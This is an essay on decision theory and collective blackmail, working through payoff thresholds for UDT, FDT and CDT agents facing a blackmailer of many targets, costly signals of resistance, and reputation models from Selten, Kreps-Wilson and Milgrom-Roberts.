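In the discussion below *Blackmail, continued*, someone suggested that UDT agents could band together for protection. The reply was that this works only if they make up a significant proportion of the group, and that 10 UDT agents among 1,000 CDT agents would still be vulnerable. Under the Baron's payoffs, he collects 10,000 from the CDT agents and spends 1,000 punishing the ten UDT agents, for a net gain of 9,000. He would break even only if there were 100 UDT agents alongside the 1,000 payers. If he could identify the ten, he would save 1,000 by sparing them, but payers would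 then have a reason to pretend to be resisters.

Now fix the size of the group at 1,000, so that each new resister is one payer fewer.

| Resisters | Payments received | Cost of punishing | Baron's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 8,900 |
| 11 | 9,890 | 1,100 | 8,790 |
| 90 | 9,100 | 9,000 | 100 |
| 91 | 9,090 | 9,100 | −10 |

Each additional resister costs the Baron 110, but he keeps threatening the group until 91 people resist. The eleventh resister loses 100 instead of 10 and makes the Baron slightly poorer, but everyone else still gets a letter.

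The one-in-eleven threshold applies if the Baron punishes every refusal, but Armstrong's prosecutors only need to punish occasionally. A payer with the Countess's payoffs gives in if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%. If the Baron punishes 11% of refusers, and his targets know this, the payers still pay. He now loses 11 on average from each refusal, so threats remain profitable until 10/(10 + 11), or about 48%, of the targets refuse. His scheme is therefore much harder to break, though resisters also lose much less than if he punished every refusal. They lose 11 on average, only 1 more than payers do.

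### When refusing makes a difference

Suppose again that the Baron punishes every refusal. In the group of 1,000, a single target's policy affects whether he makes the threat only if exactly 90 others would refuse. Whatever her policy, he threatens everybody if fewer than 90 others would refuse and nobody if more than 90 would.

UDT agents have an advantage here, because agents who follow the same procedure in the same situation will make the same choice. If there are ten of them, either all ten refuse or none do. Their shared choice decides the outcome if between 81 and 90 other people would refuse.

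Let *j* be the chance that they are jointly pivotal, and assume that the threats are certain to come if they pay. Paying then costs each of them 10. Refusing costs nothing if they are pivotal, because the Baron makes no threats, and 100 if they aren't. The average cost of refusing is 100(1 − *j*), so refusing is better when

100(1 − *j*) < 10, that is, when *j* > 0.90.

They should refuse only if they are more than 90% sure that their refusals will stop the threats.

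If the threats aren't certain to come, the ten can ignore cases where other people's refusals would have stopped the Baron anyway, since they lose nothing in those cases whatever their policy. In the remaining cases, refusing is the better policy only if it is more than nine times as likely to stop the threats as to fail. This is the earlier rule for a single target, applied to a group.

Ten agents will rarely be that sure. Suppose they know that at most 90 other people would refuse and think every number from 0 to 90 is equally likely. They are pivotal in 10 of the 91 possible cases, or about 11%, so they should pay. A set of 82 agents who all choose alike would be pivotal in 82 of the 91 cases, or just over 90%, so they should refuse. A set of 91 can stop the threats alone.

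Real people don't run identical procedures. If each of the others makes the same choice as a target only 80% of the time, she needs about 113 of them to expect 90 to refuse along with her, and more to be 90% sure that at least 90 will.

The calculation changes if the targets care about one another. When 90 others refuse, one more target who refuses stops the threats and saves the group 18,100: 10 for each of the 910 people who would have paid, including her, and 100 for each of the 90 resisters. If her refusal doesn't stop the threats, the group loses only the extra 90 that she suffers. Someone who counted everybody's losses equally would therefore refuse if her chance of stopping the threats were above about 0.5%. If she thinks every number of other refusers from 0 to 90 is equally likely, that chance is 1 in 91, or about 1.1%, so she should refuse on her own.

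So this puzzle about rational choice is partly an ordinary problem of collective action. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes work against extortion as a public good, which benefits everyone but which each person would rather leave to others. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. Such an agent couldn't undo the arrival of a letter, but it might have good reason to commit beforehand to refusing.

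### Does giving in show a flaw in UDT?

UDT contains no rule against paying, although Armstrong's word "succumb" makes paying sound like a defeat for the theory. If ten UDT agents are among a thousand payers, their best policy is to pay, and each loses 10 instead of 100.

FDT gives the same kind of advice when there is only one target. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, the agent pays if the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake often enough. In a group, refusers are threatened because leaving them out isn't worth the blackmailer's effort. Either way, the agent only has to work out how much refusing would reduce the threats.

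Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't dismiss communal blackmail as an unfair problem, either. The Baron punishes anyone who refuses, whatever their reasons, so he isn't penalising people for following a particular theory. But the case isn't a counterexample to their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. A CDT agent in the same crowd also pays and loses 10, so FDT loses its usual advantage over CDT but does no worse.

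*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reports a similar result in computer simulations, although they involved no blackmail. The agents met in pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some agents followed FDT, some always cooperated and some always betrayed, as CDT recommends. Each agent received a signal about its partner's type.

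When the signal was right 90% of the time and the types were equally common, FDT agents cooperated with partners who appeared to be FDT agents and betrayed everyone else. When it was right 60% of the time or less, they betrayed everyone and did no better than CDT agents. In another run, CDT agents began with a large majority, and FDT agents started cooperating only when the two types were about equal in number. The numbers evened out because the program kept switching a few agents to a random type. Without this, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Sharing a decision procedure was of little use to agents that seldom met their own kind or couldn't recognise them.

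Schwarz would also tell the ten to pay, for the simpler reason that the letters have already arrived. He and UDT's defenders would disagree about a larger group of resisters. Suppose 91 UDT agents have good reason to think their policy of refusal will stop the threats, but the Baron miscounts them and sends his letters anyway. Under UDT they should keep refusing, but Schwarz would tell each of them to pay.

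Schwarz imagined a person too proud ever to give in to blackmail. In a crowd of people who pay, this person does worst. Among a thousand payers, for example, he loses 100 every time because of his pride.

### Is a plea offer blackmail?

One commenter on *Blackmail, continued* doubted that Armstrong's example was blackmail. The commenter argued that blackmail, by Wikipedia's definition, involves unjustified threats, while a prosecutor who piles on charges is using valid laws. The commenter thought that whether this was unjustified depended on one's politics, and suspected that readers who disapproved of the prosecutors wanted a negative label to punish them with. The commenter added that the problem didn't arise in the same way in Germany, where it isn't a prosecutor's job to get the longest possible sentence and the terms for separate crimes don't simply add up.

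Someone replied that Armstrong wanted a rule that fitted cases people already thought of as blackmail, which required taking some cases for granted. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that plea offers are among those cases.

A better test is what the prosecutor would do if he believed the defendant did not respond to incentives. If he would bring only the lesser charge, the long list of charges is a threat and he is blackmailing her. If he would bring the whole list anyway because he thinks she deserves it, he is offering her leniency, even though the offer itself may be identical.

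*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as an example of a "legitimate" threat. It suggests that people accept a kind of threat as legitimate when its existence leaves the average person better off. Prosecution in general probably passes this test, but adding charges only to avoid a trial may well not.

The answer doesn't change what a self-interested defendant should do. If refusing won't make prosecutors less likely to threaten her, she should compare the plea with the sentence she can expect at trial. The answer matters more for how one should feel about people who resist. People who make it unprofitable for the Baron to send letters benefit everyone, but people who make it unprofitable to prosecute burglars don't.

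A doctor in Finland described a threat that is harder to defend. Relatives of elderly patients often threatened him with time-consuming complaints or bad publicity in the local newspaper unless he moved a fairly healthy grandfather into a nursing home ahead of the queue. He had never given in, and the worst he had suffered was some badmouthing. He thought such threats often worked in the United States because enough trials and press stories had gone badly for doctors there.

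If he is right, a blackmailer can profit from examples set by other people. A family that has never sued anyone can frighten its doctor with other families' lawsuits. The one-in-eleven threshold then no longer applies, because it depends on the same blackmailer paying for the punishments and collecting the payments.

### A blackmailer who follows a script

Other commenters objected that the discussion assumed clever blackmailers. One of them wrote the prosecutor as a few lines of code that threaten many charges, then convict the defendant reasonably if she pleads guilty and as harshly as possible if she doesn't. This program responds only to her plea, so nothing else she signals will change what it does.

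If nobody chose the script with defendants' reactions in mind, refusing can't reduce the number of threats, so a UDT agent applies Ellsberg's cut-off. Another commenter answered that prosecutors follow the script because it works. They may never think about this themselves, since it is enough that their superiors reward them for following it. The commenter said the justice system was far from a rational agent but did respond to incentives.

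This makes refusal worthwhile in principle, but only if enough people refuse. The script's author pointed out that a small minority of UDT agents wouldn't stop it from working. Prosecutors would start paying attention to signals only if a majority of defendants sent credible ones, or if punishing people as harshly as possible became a noticeable burden. The ten resisters among a thousand payers therefore can't change a script that somebody keeps because it is profitable, any more than they could change one that nobody chose.

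Under FAWS's rule, the Countess should refuse any blackmailer whom somebody deliberately made indifferent to her answer. This rule gives poor results when she is one of a thousand targets. The other 999 are reason enough to make the blackmailer indifferent, and she loses 90 by following the rule.

The commenters also disagreed about how much a refusal burdens a prosecutor. One argued that harsh treatment must be burdensome, since prosecutors would otherwise take every suspect to trial on a long list of charges. The script's author replied that this was the wrong comparison, because once a defendant has refused, the prosecutor has to prepare a trial anyway, and a trial on many charges takes little more effort than a trial on a few.

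If this is true, American prosecutors are in a much stronger position than the Baron. Suppose a trial on a few charges costs a prosecutor 100 and the additional charges cost him 1 more. He doesn't need to commit to an expensive punishment, because the additional charges add almost nothing to the cost of a trial he would have to hold anyway. As long as the courts can cope with the trials, the threat is worth making if it persuades one in a hundred of the defendants who would otherwise have gone to trial. The Baron has to give up when one target in eleven refuses, but this prosecutor can carry on until about 99% of these defendants refuse.

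## Why claiming to be a resister does not earn an exemption

A resister in a crowd of payers costs the Baron 100 to punish and never pays him anything, so he would prefer not to threaten her. One commenter on *Blackmail, continued* therefore thought that a sensible UDT agent would make her resistance clear and the blackmailer would pick an easier target. The reply was that the blackmailer would still have to threaten her unless he had a definite way of telling such agents from everyone else, because other people would pretend to be like her.

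### Free announcements

In the earlier example of 10 resisters and 1,000 payers, the Baron makes 9,000 by threatening everyone. If he promised not to write to anyone who announces that she will never pay, the resisters would announce it, but so would every payer, since the announcement costs nothing and saves 10. The Baron would then have nobody left to threaten and would earn nothing, so he does better to ignore announcements.

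A resister gains nothing by repeating her claim more firmly, because a payer can say the same words. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly argues that targets want to look as if they won't give in and threateners want to look as if they will follow through, whatever they really intend, so each side should judge the other only by the strength of its signals.

Claiming to be a resister is no more convincing when there is only one target, because a Countess who would pay has every reason to tell the Baron that she wouldn't. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, refusal protected the share-trading agent because the researcher had read its source code and didn't need to ask whether it would pay.

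### How many imitators the Baron can tolerate

Now suppose there is some sign of resistance that all ten resisters show and that a share *m* of the payers can fake. If the Baron exempts everyone who shows it, he saves 10 × 100 = 1,000 in punishments. He loses a payment of 10 from each of 1,000*m* imitators, or 10,000*m* altogether. The exemption is worth making only if

10,000*m* < 1,000, that is, when *m* < 0.10.

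| Share of payers who can fake the sign | Baron's gain if he exempts those who show it | Baron's gain if he threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 9,000 |

A payer who imitates a resister would still pay if the Baron threatened him. One commenter wondered whether CDT agents might have reason to imitate UDT agents in their final decision as well as in their earlier signals, and noted that the game ends as soon as the target answers. A payer can keep up the pretence through any number of earlier steps, but when he answers the threat, refusing would cost him 90 more than paying and gain him nothing. His answer is therefore the most reliable sign of whether he is a resister, but the Baron sees it only after sending the letter.

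The limit of one payer in ten depends on how many resisters there are. In effect, the Baron treats the people who show the sign as a smaller group and applies his one-in-eleven threshold to them. Ten resisters and 100 imitators put him exactly on that threshold. He could tolerate nearly 500 imitators if there were 50 resisters, but no more than nine if there were only one, so a lone resister needs a sign that more than 99% of payers can't fake.

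How much the punisher loses by punishing also matters. The prosecutor who loses 100 by going to trial, and only 1 more by pressing extra charges, saves 1 when he drops those charges against a defendant who will go to trial anyway. But he loses 100 when he drops them against an imitator who would otherwise have pleaded guilty, because he then has to hold a trial. One successful imitator cancels the savings from a hundred resisters, so this prosecutor has very little reason to look for signs of resistance.

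### What the payers conclude

Even a sign of being a resister that nobody could fake might not earn an exemption. Another commenter pointed out that the blackmailer also has to show the payers that he can tell them apart from resisters. Otherwise, if he lets the resisters off, the payers may think he would let them off too.

The ten exemptions save the Baron 1,000. Each payer who draws the wrong conclusion and refuses costs him 110. If ten of the 1,000 payers do this, he would have been better off threatening everyone.

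This could easily happen. Imagine a payer who thinks it equally likely that the Baron punishes ordinary refusers and that he is bluffing. He pays, because 50% is well above his 10% cut-off. He then hears that a neighbour announced she would refuse and that nothing happened to her. A bluffing Baron would certainly have left her alone, while a serious one would have done so only if he recognised her as a true resister. Let *t* be the chance, in the payer's opinion, that a serious Baron would have recognised her. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the Baron is serious falls from 50% to

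*t* / (1 + *t*),

which is above 10% only if *t* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. If the payer hears of ten such neighbours and treats each as separate evidence, *t* has to be above about 80%. The Baron can therefore spare ten known resisters safely only if the payers already have a good deal of faith in his judgement of character.

The Baron might try to keep the exemptions secret, but he would then need the resisters to be discreet, which conflicts with the usual advice to refuse in public. A target who tells the whole town that she won't pay forces him to choose between punishing her and damaging his reputation for carrying out threats. If she could convince him privately, he would find it easier to spare her.

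As the commenters observed, whether "UDT agents can credibly distinguish themselves" depends on the blackmailers and payers as well as the UDT agents. The resister must have some way of showing what she is, and the Baron must be able to recognise it. The payers must be unable to copy that signal and must also know why he spared her. In Armstrong's world of rational mind-readers, these conditions are met automatically, but elsewhere somebody has to supply the evidence.

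### Signals that cost too much to fake

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied a similar problem in hiring. An employer can't observe applicants' productivity, and unproductive applicants have no reason to admit it. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 each and the other produces 2 each. An amount *y* of education costs a worker in the first group *y* and a worker in the second *y*/2. Education doesn't change what anyone produces. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to the rest.

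Education therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers don't get it if *y*\* is more than 1, and the more productive ones do if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is correct. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs productive people less. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

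Blackmail differs from hiring because payers and resisters have different amounts to gain. An exemption saves a payer the 10 he would hand over, but it saves a resister a punishment of 100, since she would refuse to pay. A signal that costs both types the same can therefore separate them if it costs between 10 and 100. For example, a resister could burn banknotes worth 11 on her doorstep. No payer would copy her, because he can satisfy the Baron for 10.

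Burning the money means spending 11 to avoid paying 10, so a self-interested UDT agent would rather pay the Baron. Burning it makes sense for Schwarz's proud man, who will refuse whatever happens and would lose 100 without the signal. It could also make sense for someone who would rather burn the money than let the Baron have it.

For an agent choosing a policy to protect herself, the signal must cost her less than 10 and cost a payer more than 10, which requires Spence's assumption again. If the signal cost resisters half as much as payers, as in his example, a signal that cost a payer 11 would cost her 5.50, and she would be 4.50 better off than if she had paid the Baron.

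It is hard to think of such a signal. Able students may find studying easier, but resisters don't obviously find anything easier except refusing. The best candidate is a forfeit that a target loses if she ever pays a blackmailer. A resister expects never to lose it. But if the Baron exempts everyone who puts up a forfeit, a payer who puts one up never loses it either. The exception is a forfeit of more than 90, because paying the Baron would then cost a payer more than the punishment, so putting up that much makes her a resister.

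Spence also found that many different requirements can be self-sustaining. In his example, the required education level *y*\* can be anywhere between 1 and 2, and a higher level only raises the cost for the people who get educated. If the Baron had come to expect bonfires worth 60, he would mistake a resister who burned 20 for an imitator, even though no payer would burn that much.

### Checking some of the claims

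The Baron could investigate the claims himself. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models people who pretend to belong to a group to get something reserved for its members, such as a minor who buys alcohol with a fake driving licence. A check costs the inspector *d*. Letting an imitator through costs him *l*, and an imitator has a chance *p* of passing the check. It is worth checking someone who claims to be a member only if the probability that she is an imitator is greater than

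*d* / (*l*(1 − *p*)).

For the Baron, *l* is the payment of 10 that he loses by exempting an imitator. Suppose a check costs him 1 and exposes four imitators in five. He should then check people who show the sign if more than 1/(10 × 0.8), or 12.5%, of them are imitators. If the share is lower, he stops checking and more payers pretend to be resisters, but if it is higher, he checks everyone who shows the sign and pretending becomes unattractive. The share therefore settles at 12.5%, or one imitator for every seven resisters. With ten resisters, there are one or two imitators among the 1,000 payers, and the Baron makes about 9,986 on average, compared with 9,000 if he threatens everyone.

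This depends on exposed imitators paying more than they would have paid without pretending. Suppose the Baron demands 20 instead of 10 from anyone he catches pretending. If he checks 62.5% of claims, a payer who can fake the sign for free gains nothing on average by doing so. But if exposed imitators pay only the usual 10, every payer who can fake the sign for free will do so, since one in five will get away with it. If all 1,000 can, the Baron has to check 1,010 people and collects from about 800. This leaves him with 6,990, so he would go back to ignoring the sign.

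Fearon's most surprising result is that, when the inspector checks only some claims, the amount of imitation depends on the inspector's costs and not on how badly imitators want to pass. If the Baron doubles his demand to 20, payers have more reason to pretend, but he also has more reason to check, and the share of imitators among those who show the sign falls to 6.25%. Adding payers to the group doesn't increase the number of imitators either, because that number depends on how many resisters there are. Resisters therefore do much better here than under the one-in-ten condition, where a fixed share of payers could fake the sign, so a larger crowd meant more imitators.

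However, Fearon's inspector can look for facts that exist before he checks, such as the date of birth a shopkeeper reads on a customer's licence. A blackmailer instead wants to know what someone would do under a threat, and the surest way to find out is to threaten her. If she really is a resister, he loses 100 by testing her this way. For convenience, Fearon also assumes that a check never mistakes a genuine member for an imitator. If the Baron's check wrongly failed one resister in a hundred, and he then threatened and punished her, the mistakes would add an average loss of 1 for each resister he checked, equal to the loss from the check itself.

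### Feelings that show

The Baron's task would be easier if resisters couldn't hide that they were resisters. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that people can benefit from feelings they can't hide. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. In his model, people come to have tastes that help them commit to actions that will later look unattractive.

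Refusing a blackmailer is an action of this kind. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes how Frank's later book applies the idea to anger, which makes people punish someone who has cheated them even when, on a calm calculation, they would do better to let it go. An angry or proud target might refuse the Baron for the same reason. If her temper is plain to see and hard to fake, he can tell her from someone who would pay without reading her mind.

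*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) illustrates the advantage with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 4 euros, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who will accept anything may be offered nothing. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject less than 2, he does best to offer her 2. She gains from being known to reject low offers, even though she loses money whenever she rejects one.

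A responder's advantage from a reputation for stubbornness can disappear when proposers can choose their partners, because they prefer responders who reject less. A stubborn responder may end up with no deal. A target of blackmail wants to be passed over, so she has more to gain from such a reputation than the responder does. Targets who would pay therefore also have more to gain from imitating it.

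Frank's account therefore has the same weakness as a spoken announcement. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that once committed people are established, someone who only seems committed could do better than they do if others can't judge perfectly. They set this problem aside and cite evidence that people do reject unfair offers and take revenge. That is good evidence that some people are committed, but weaker evidence that a stranger can identify them, which the Baron has to do before he writes his letters.

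In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank himself describes a society in which honest and dishonest people coexist. He has argued that natural selection should favour closer scrutiny when being cheated is more costly. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that, by the same reasoning, people will become better at manipulation when cheating brings larger rewards. Blackmailers and payers could end up in a similar arms race, with no guarantee that blackmailers would stay ahead.

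*Emotions as strategic signals* raises the more basic objection that Frank's theory relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", roughly the idea that it can be rational to keep an agreement with others who would keep it, even when one would gain by breaking it. Critics have attacked this idea severely. The objection is weaker in the case of pride, though, because Schwarz's proud man prefers to refuse, and the Baron can predict this without a special theory of rationality.

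### A record of past refusals

A target who has refused before can point to her past refusals instead of only saying she will refuse. Those refusals are also good evidence for the payers. If they saw the Baron punish her last year and he leaves her alone this year, they have reason to think he has learned that she won't pay, and less reason to think he has stopped punishing people who refuse.

But she has to earn the record by suffering the punishment, which leaves her 90 worse off than paying. If one refusal exempted her from all later demands of 10, she would need to avoid more than nine of them to come out ahead. A payer who expected twenty more demands would also refuse once, losing an extra 90 to save 200. He would then have a genuine record of refusal, although he might still pay when he had few demands left to avoid.

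A refusal is therefore most convincing when the target had little to gain from being seen to refuse. Someone who refuses the last demand she will ever receive can't be doing so to build a reputation, but by then she has no use for a reputation. A defendant who expects to face a prosecutor only once is in this position. Spence restricted his model to people who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and treated the cost of the signal as a substitute for that reputation. Most people who face a blackmailer only once can't rely on a record either.

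The record also has to reach the people making the threats. The Finnish doctor's refusals didn't end the threats, perhaps because new relatives didn't know how he had responded to the last family. He also mentioned a couple of cases in which he made the decision the relatives demanded because it happened to be medically right, and he worried about the signal this sent. An outsider couldn't have told whether he had followed his judgement or given in to the threat.

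### Readable source code

Software agents might avoid some of these difficulties by letting the blackmailer read their code. He could then find out how a target would answer a threat without sending one. This works only if the program he reads is the one that will make the decision, since a payer could show him a resister's code and run something else. The payers must also be able to read the code, or at least know that he can.

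Even then, *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner between two agents who can simulate each other perfectly. Some people have argued that if only one side can predict the other, the side that can't predict has the advantage, because it can make commitments that the other side can verify. On this view, a resister would be in a strong position if the Baron can read its code and does so.

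In a group, the Baron may have good reason not to spare resisters. If he reads everyone's code and spares the ten resisters, he makes 10,000 instead of 9,000. But payers who can rewrite their own code then have an incentive to become resisters. They might also adopt a surrogate goal, an added aim meant to draw threats away from what they value. Each payer who becomes a resister costs the Baron 10, just as an imitator would. If more than 100 of the 1,000 payers can rewrite themselves, he loses more by sparing resisters than he saves, even though nobody has deceived him.

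The Baron could avoid this by committing to threaten everyone without looking at their code. If only one payer then rewrote himself as a resister, he would lose 100 instead of 10. To make the threats unprofitable, 82 payers would have to join the ten resisters, and the Baron would have to find out before he sent the letters.

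## Game models of one threatener and many targets

The examples so far assume that the Baron punishes people who refuse. But each punishment leaves him worse off, and the person he punishes still won't pay. His targets therefore need some reason to believe that he would carry out his threat. Theorists have offered two. The threatener may punish to protect a reputation that gains him more than he loses by punishing. Or he may be able to punish only a few people, but choose them in a way that makes every target expect to be among them.

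### The chain-store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain with a branch in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local trader decides whether to open a rival shop. If he does, the chain can share the market with him or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is more profitable in any single town, but it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. Opening a shop corresponds to refusing a blackmailer, staying out corresponds to paying, and the price war corresponds to the punishment.

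Suppose the Baron has twenty targets and writes to them one at a time, and each knows how he treated the people before her. Once the last target has refused, nobody is left to frighten, so publishing her letters would only cost him money. She knows this and refuses. The nineteenth target knows that punishing her wouldn't help him either, because the last one will refuse whatever he does, so she refuses as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth target and so on back to the first, and it would also apply to 20,000 targets.

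Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is strange, because even if the chain has fought every rival so far, the next one is supposed to conclude that it will not fight him. In an earlier version of his own paper, Selten (1974) called the result a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining what people do would take a theory of limited rationality.

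The argument assumes that the Baron decides afresh after every refusal. It also assumes that his payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Later work showed that relaxing the second assumption very slightly makes the threat credible again.

### A small suspicion restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that the rivals are not quite sure what kind of chain they face. It probably loses money in a price war, but there is a small chance that it enjoys fighting and will always fight. Similarly, suppose the Baron is almost certainly an ordinary man who would rather not publish anything, but might be vindictive and punish every refusal for pleasure.

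Kreps and Wilson give a rival 0 for staying out, *b* for opening without a fight and *b* − 1 for opening and facing a price war, where *b* lies between 0 and 1. A target of the Baron loses 10 if she pays, nothing if she refuses and he does not punish her, and 100 if she refuses and he does. Relative to paying, and in units of 100, her payoffs are 0, 0.1 and −0.9. So *b* is 0.1, which is Ellsberg's cut-off of 10%.

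The threatener loses 1 by carrying out a punishment and gains *a* from a payment, where *a* must be greater than 1. The Baron, who lost 100 by publishing and gained 10 from a payment, fails this condition, so suppose for now that he loses only 5 by publishing. Then *a* is 10/5, or 2.

With *n* targets left, including the one who is deciding, she pays if she thinks the chance that he is vindictive is greater than

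*b*ⁿ = 0.1ⁿ.

The last target pays only if she thinks the chance that the Baron is vindictive is above 10%. With two targets left the threshold is 1%, and with three left it is 0.1%. If everyone starts out thinking the chance is 0.5%, all but the last two pay.

The powers come from reasoning backward again from the last target. Only a vindictive Baron would punish her, so she refuses unless she puts the chance that he is vindictive above her 10% cut-off. An ordinary Baron would therefore like to punish the next-to-last target, so that the last one thinks he is vindictive. If he always did so, the last target would learn nothing from the punishment and would still refuse. If he never did so, a punishment would prove him vindictive and she would certainly pay, so he would gain by punishing. In equilibrium he punishes just often enough that a target who has seen a punishment puts the chance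 that he is vindictive at exactly 10%. This happens when the overall chance of punishment is 5%, because the initial 0.5% chance that he is vindictive is a tenth of that. But 5% is below the next-to-last target's own cut-off, so she refuses.

With three targets left, a punishment only has to raise suspicion to 1%, the level at which the next target is undecided. The overall chance of punishment can then be 50%, well above the cut-off, so the target pays. With more than three targets left, the existing suspicion of 0.5% is enough to make the next target pay, so an ordinary Baron would punish any refusal rather than give himself away.

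| Targets left | Chance of punishment if she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 100% | pays |
| 3 | 50% | pays |
| 2 | 5% | refuses |
| 1, after he let the last refusal drop | 0% | refuses |
| 1, after he punished the last refusal | 10% | undecided, pays half the time |

The probability of one half in the last row keeps an ordinary Baron indifferent about punishing the next-to-last target, because punishing her costs him 5 and gives him an even chance of collecting 10. He gains 180 from the first eighteen targets and, on average, nothing from the other two, even though he probably never wanted to punish anyone.

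Each time the targets' suspicion that the threatener is vindictive falls by a factor of ten, he loses only about one more payment. If they thought there was one chance in two million that he was vindictive, all but the last six would still pay. In Kreps and Wilson's example, the cut-off is 50% and the suspicion is one in a thousand, and every rival stays out while more than ten rivals remain.

A single unpunished refusal also destroys this kind of reputation, because it proves that the Baron is ordinary. Selten's argument then applies, and nobody pays him again. Kreps and Wilson admit that this "loaded the deck", since a reputation is worth more when a single lapse destroys it. A real blackmailer's reputation might survive one unpunished refusal, for example if he could blame a lost letter.

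### When punishing is expensive

Kreps and Wilson find that even when a payment does not exceed the cost of a punishment, early targets still pay if the series is long enough, though play near the end becomes more complicated. A Baron who loses 100 by publishing needs more than ten later payments of 10 to recover the cost, so his threats lose their force while many people are still on his list.

The threatener also has to be patient. Let ρ be the value to him today of a payment of 1 from the next target. An endless series of targets who each pay 10 is then worth 10ρ/(1 − ρ) to him, which covers a punishment costing him 100 only if ρ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If ρ is lower, he will give up at the first refusal.

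Milgrom and Roberts allow for resisters as well. In their model, some rivals have such poor alternatives that they open a shop even when they are certain of a price war. Let *s* be the share of such people. When the series is long, an ordinary threatener who has punished every refusal so far will keep doing so if the cost of a punishment, counted in payments, is less than

ρ(1 − *s*) / (1 − ρ(1 − *s*)).

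If he is very patient, so that ρ is close to 1, this is (1 − *s*)/*s*. A punishment costs the original Baron ten payments, so he keeps punishing as long as *s* is below one in eleven. Threatening a crowd was profitable below this same threshold for a man who was sure to carry out his threats, but here the threshold determines whether a man who dislikes carrying them out will do it anyway. If ρ is 0.95, he keeps punishing only if fewer than about 4.3% of his targets resist.

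Milgrom and Roberts also put an upper limit on how many times targets other than resisters will refuse a threatener who always punishes. Suppose nobody's cut-off is above 25%. A target refuses only if she thinks the chance of punishment is below her cut-off, so each time he punishes a refusal, the suspicion that he is committed to punishing must grow more than fourfold. If that suspicion starts at about one in a thousand, there can be at most four such refusals, because a fifth would push it above 100%. The limit is nine refusals if it starts at one in a million, and fourteen if it starts at one in a billion. The limit does not depend on the number of targets.

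### Does anyone have to doubt his motives?

A Baron may be able to make credible threats even when all his targets know he is ordinary, if he isn't sure what they know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two rivals that carries over to blackmail. There are three equally likely situations. The Baron is vindictive in the first and ordinary in the other two. The first target always knows which situation she is in. The second target can recognise the third situation, but can't tell the first from the second. An ordinary Baron can't tell the second from the third, so he doesn't know whether the second target knows he is ordinary.

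Suppose punishing costs him 2, a payment brings him 10, and each target's cut-off is 20%. If the first target refuses and he lets it drop, the second will realise that he is ordinary and refuse too. If he punishes the first target, there is an even chance that the second is still unsure, in which case she would think it 50% likely that he was vindictive, and pay. Punishing therefore gains him an average of 5 − 2 = 3, so he would do it. The first target therefore pays, even in the third situation, when both targets know that he is ordinary.

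With an endless series of targets, the threat can work even if everyone knows the Baron's payoffs, because there is no last target from whom it could unravel. If the Baron is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which he would punish every refusal and everyone pays. But there is also one in which everyone refuses and he never punishes, and there are infinitely many in between. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that the endless version had no real predictive power and preferred to study a finite series with a little doubt about the threatener's payoffs.

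The results also depend on which small doubt the targets have about the threatener. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from a long enough game by cleverly choosing what the players are slightly unsure about. If the Baron's targets suspected he might punish only people who pay, they would behave quite differently. Game theory doesn't determine which small suspicions people have. The models therefore show that threats against a crowd can be credible without a binding commitment, but they don't show that a particular blackmailer's threats are credible.

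### Pledges never to negotiate

A target may also have a reputation to protect. A government that faces many hostage-takers is in a position similar to the chain's, but it protects its reputation by refusing demands instead of starting price wars.

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modelled when a government would want to commit to never negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an abduction is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain by it. The game can end with no attack, a failed abduction, or a successful abduction with or without concessions.

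Suppose a concession is worth 100 to the terrorists, holding hostages without getting one costs them 20, and a failed abduction costs them 50. If half of all abductions fail and the government gives in with probability *c*, an attack brings them on average

0.5 × (100*c* − 20(1 − *c*)) − 0.5 × 50 = 60*c* − 35.

They attack only if they think the government is more than about 58% likely to give in. If they believe the government's pledge not to give in, they do not attack.

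Lapan and Sandler found that a pledge works this way only if the terrorists believe it and gain only from concessions, and if the government knows in advance what it could lose by refusing and spends enough on protection to prevent successful abductions.

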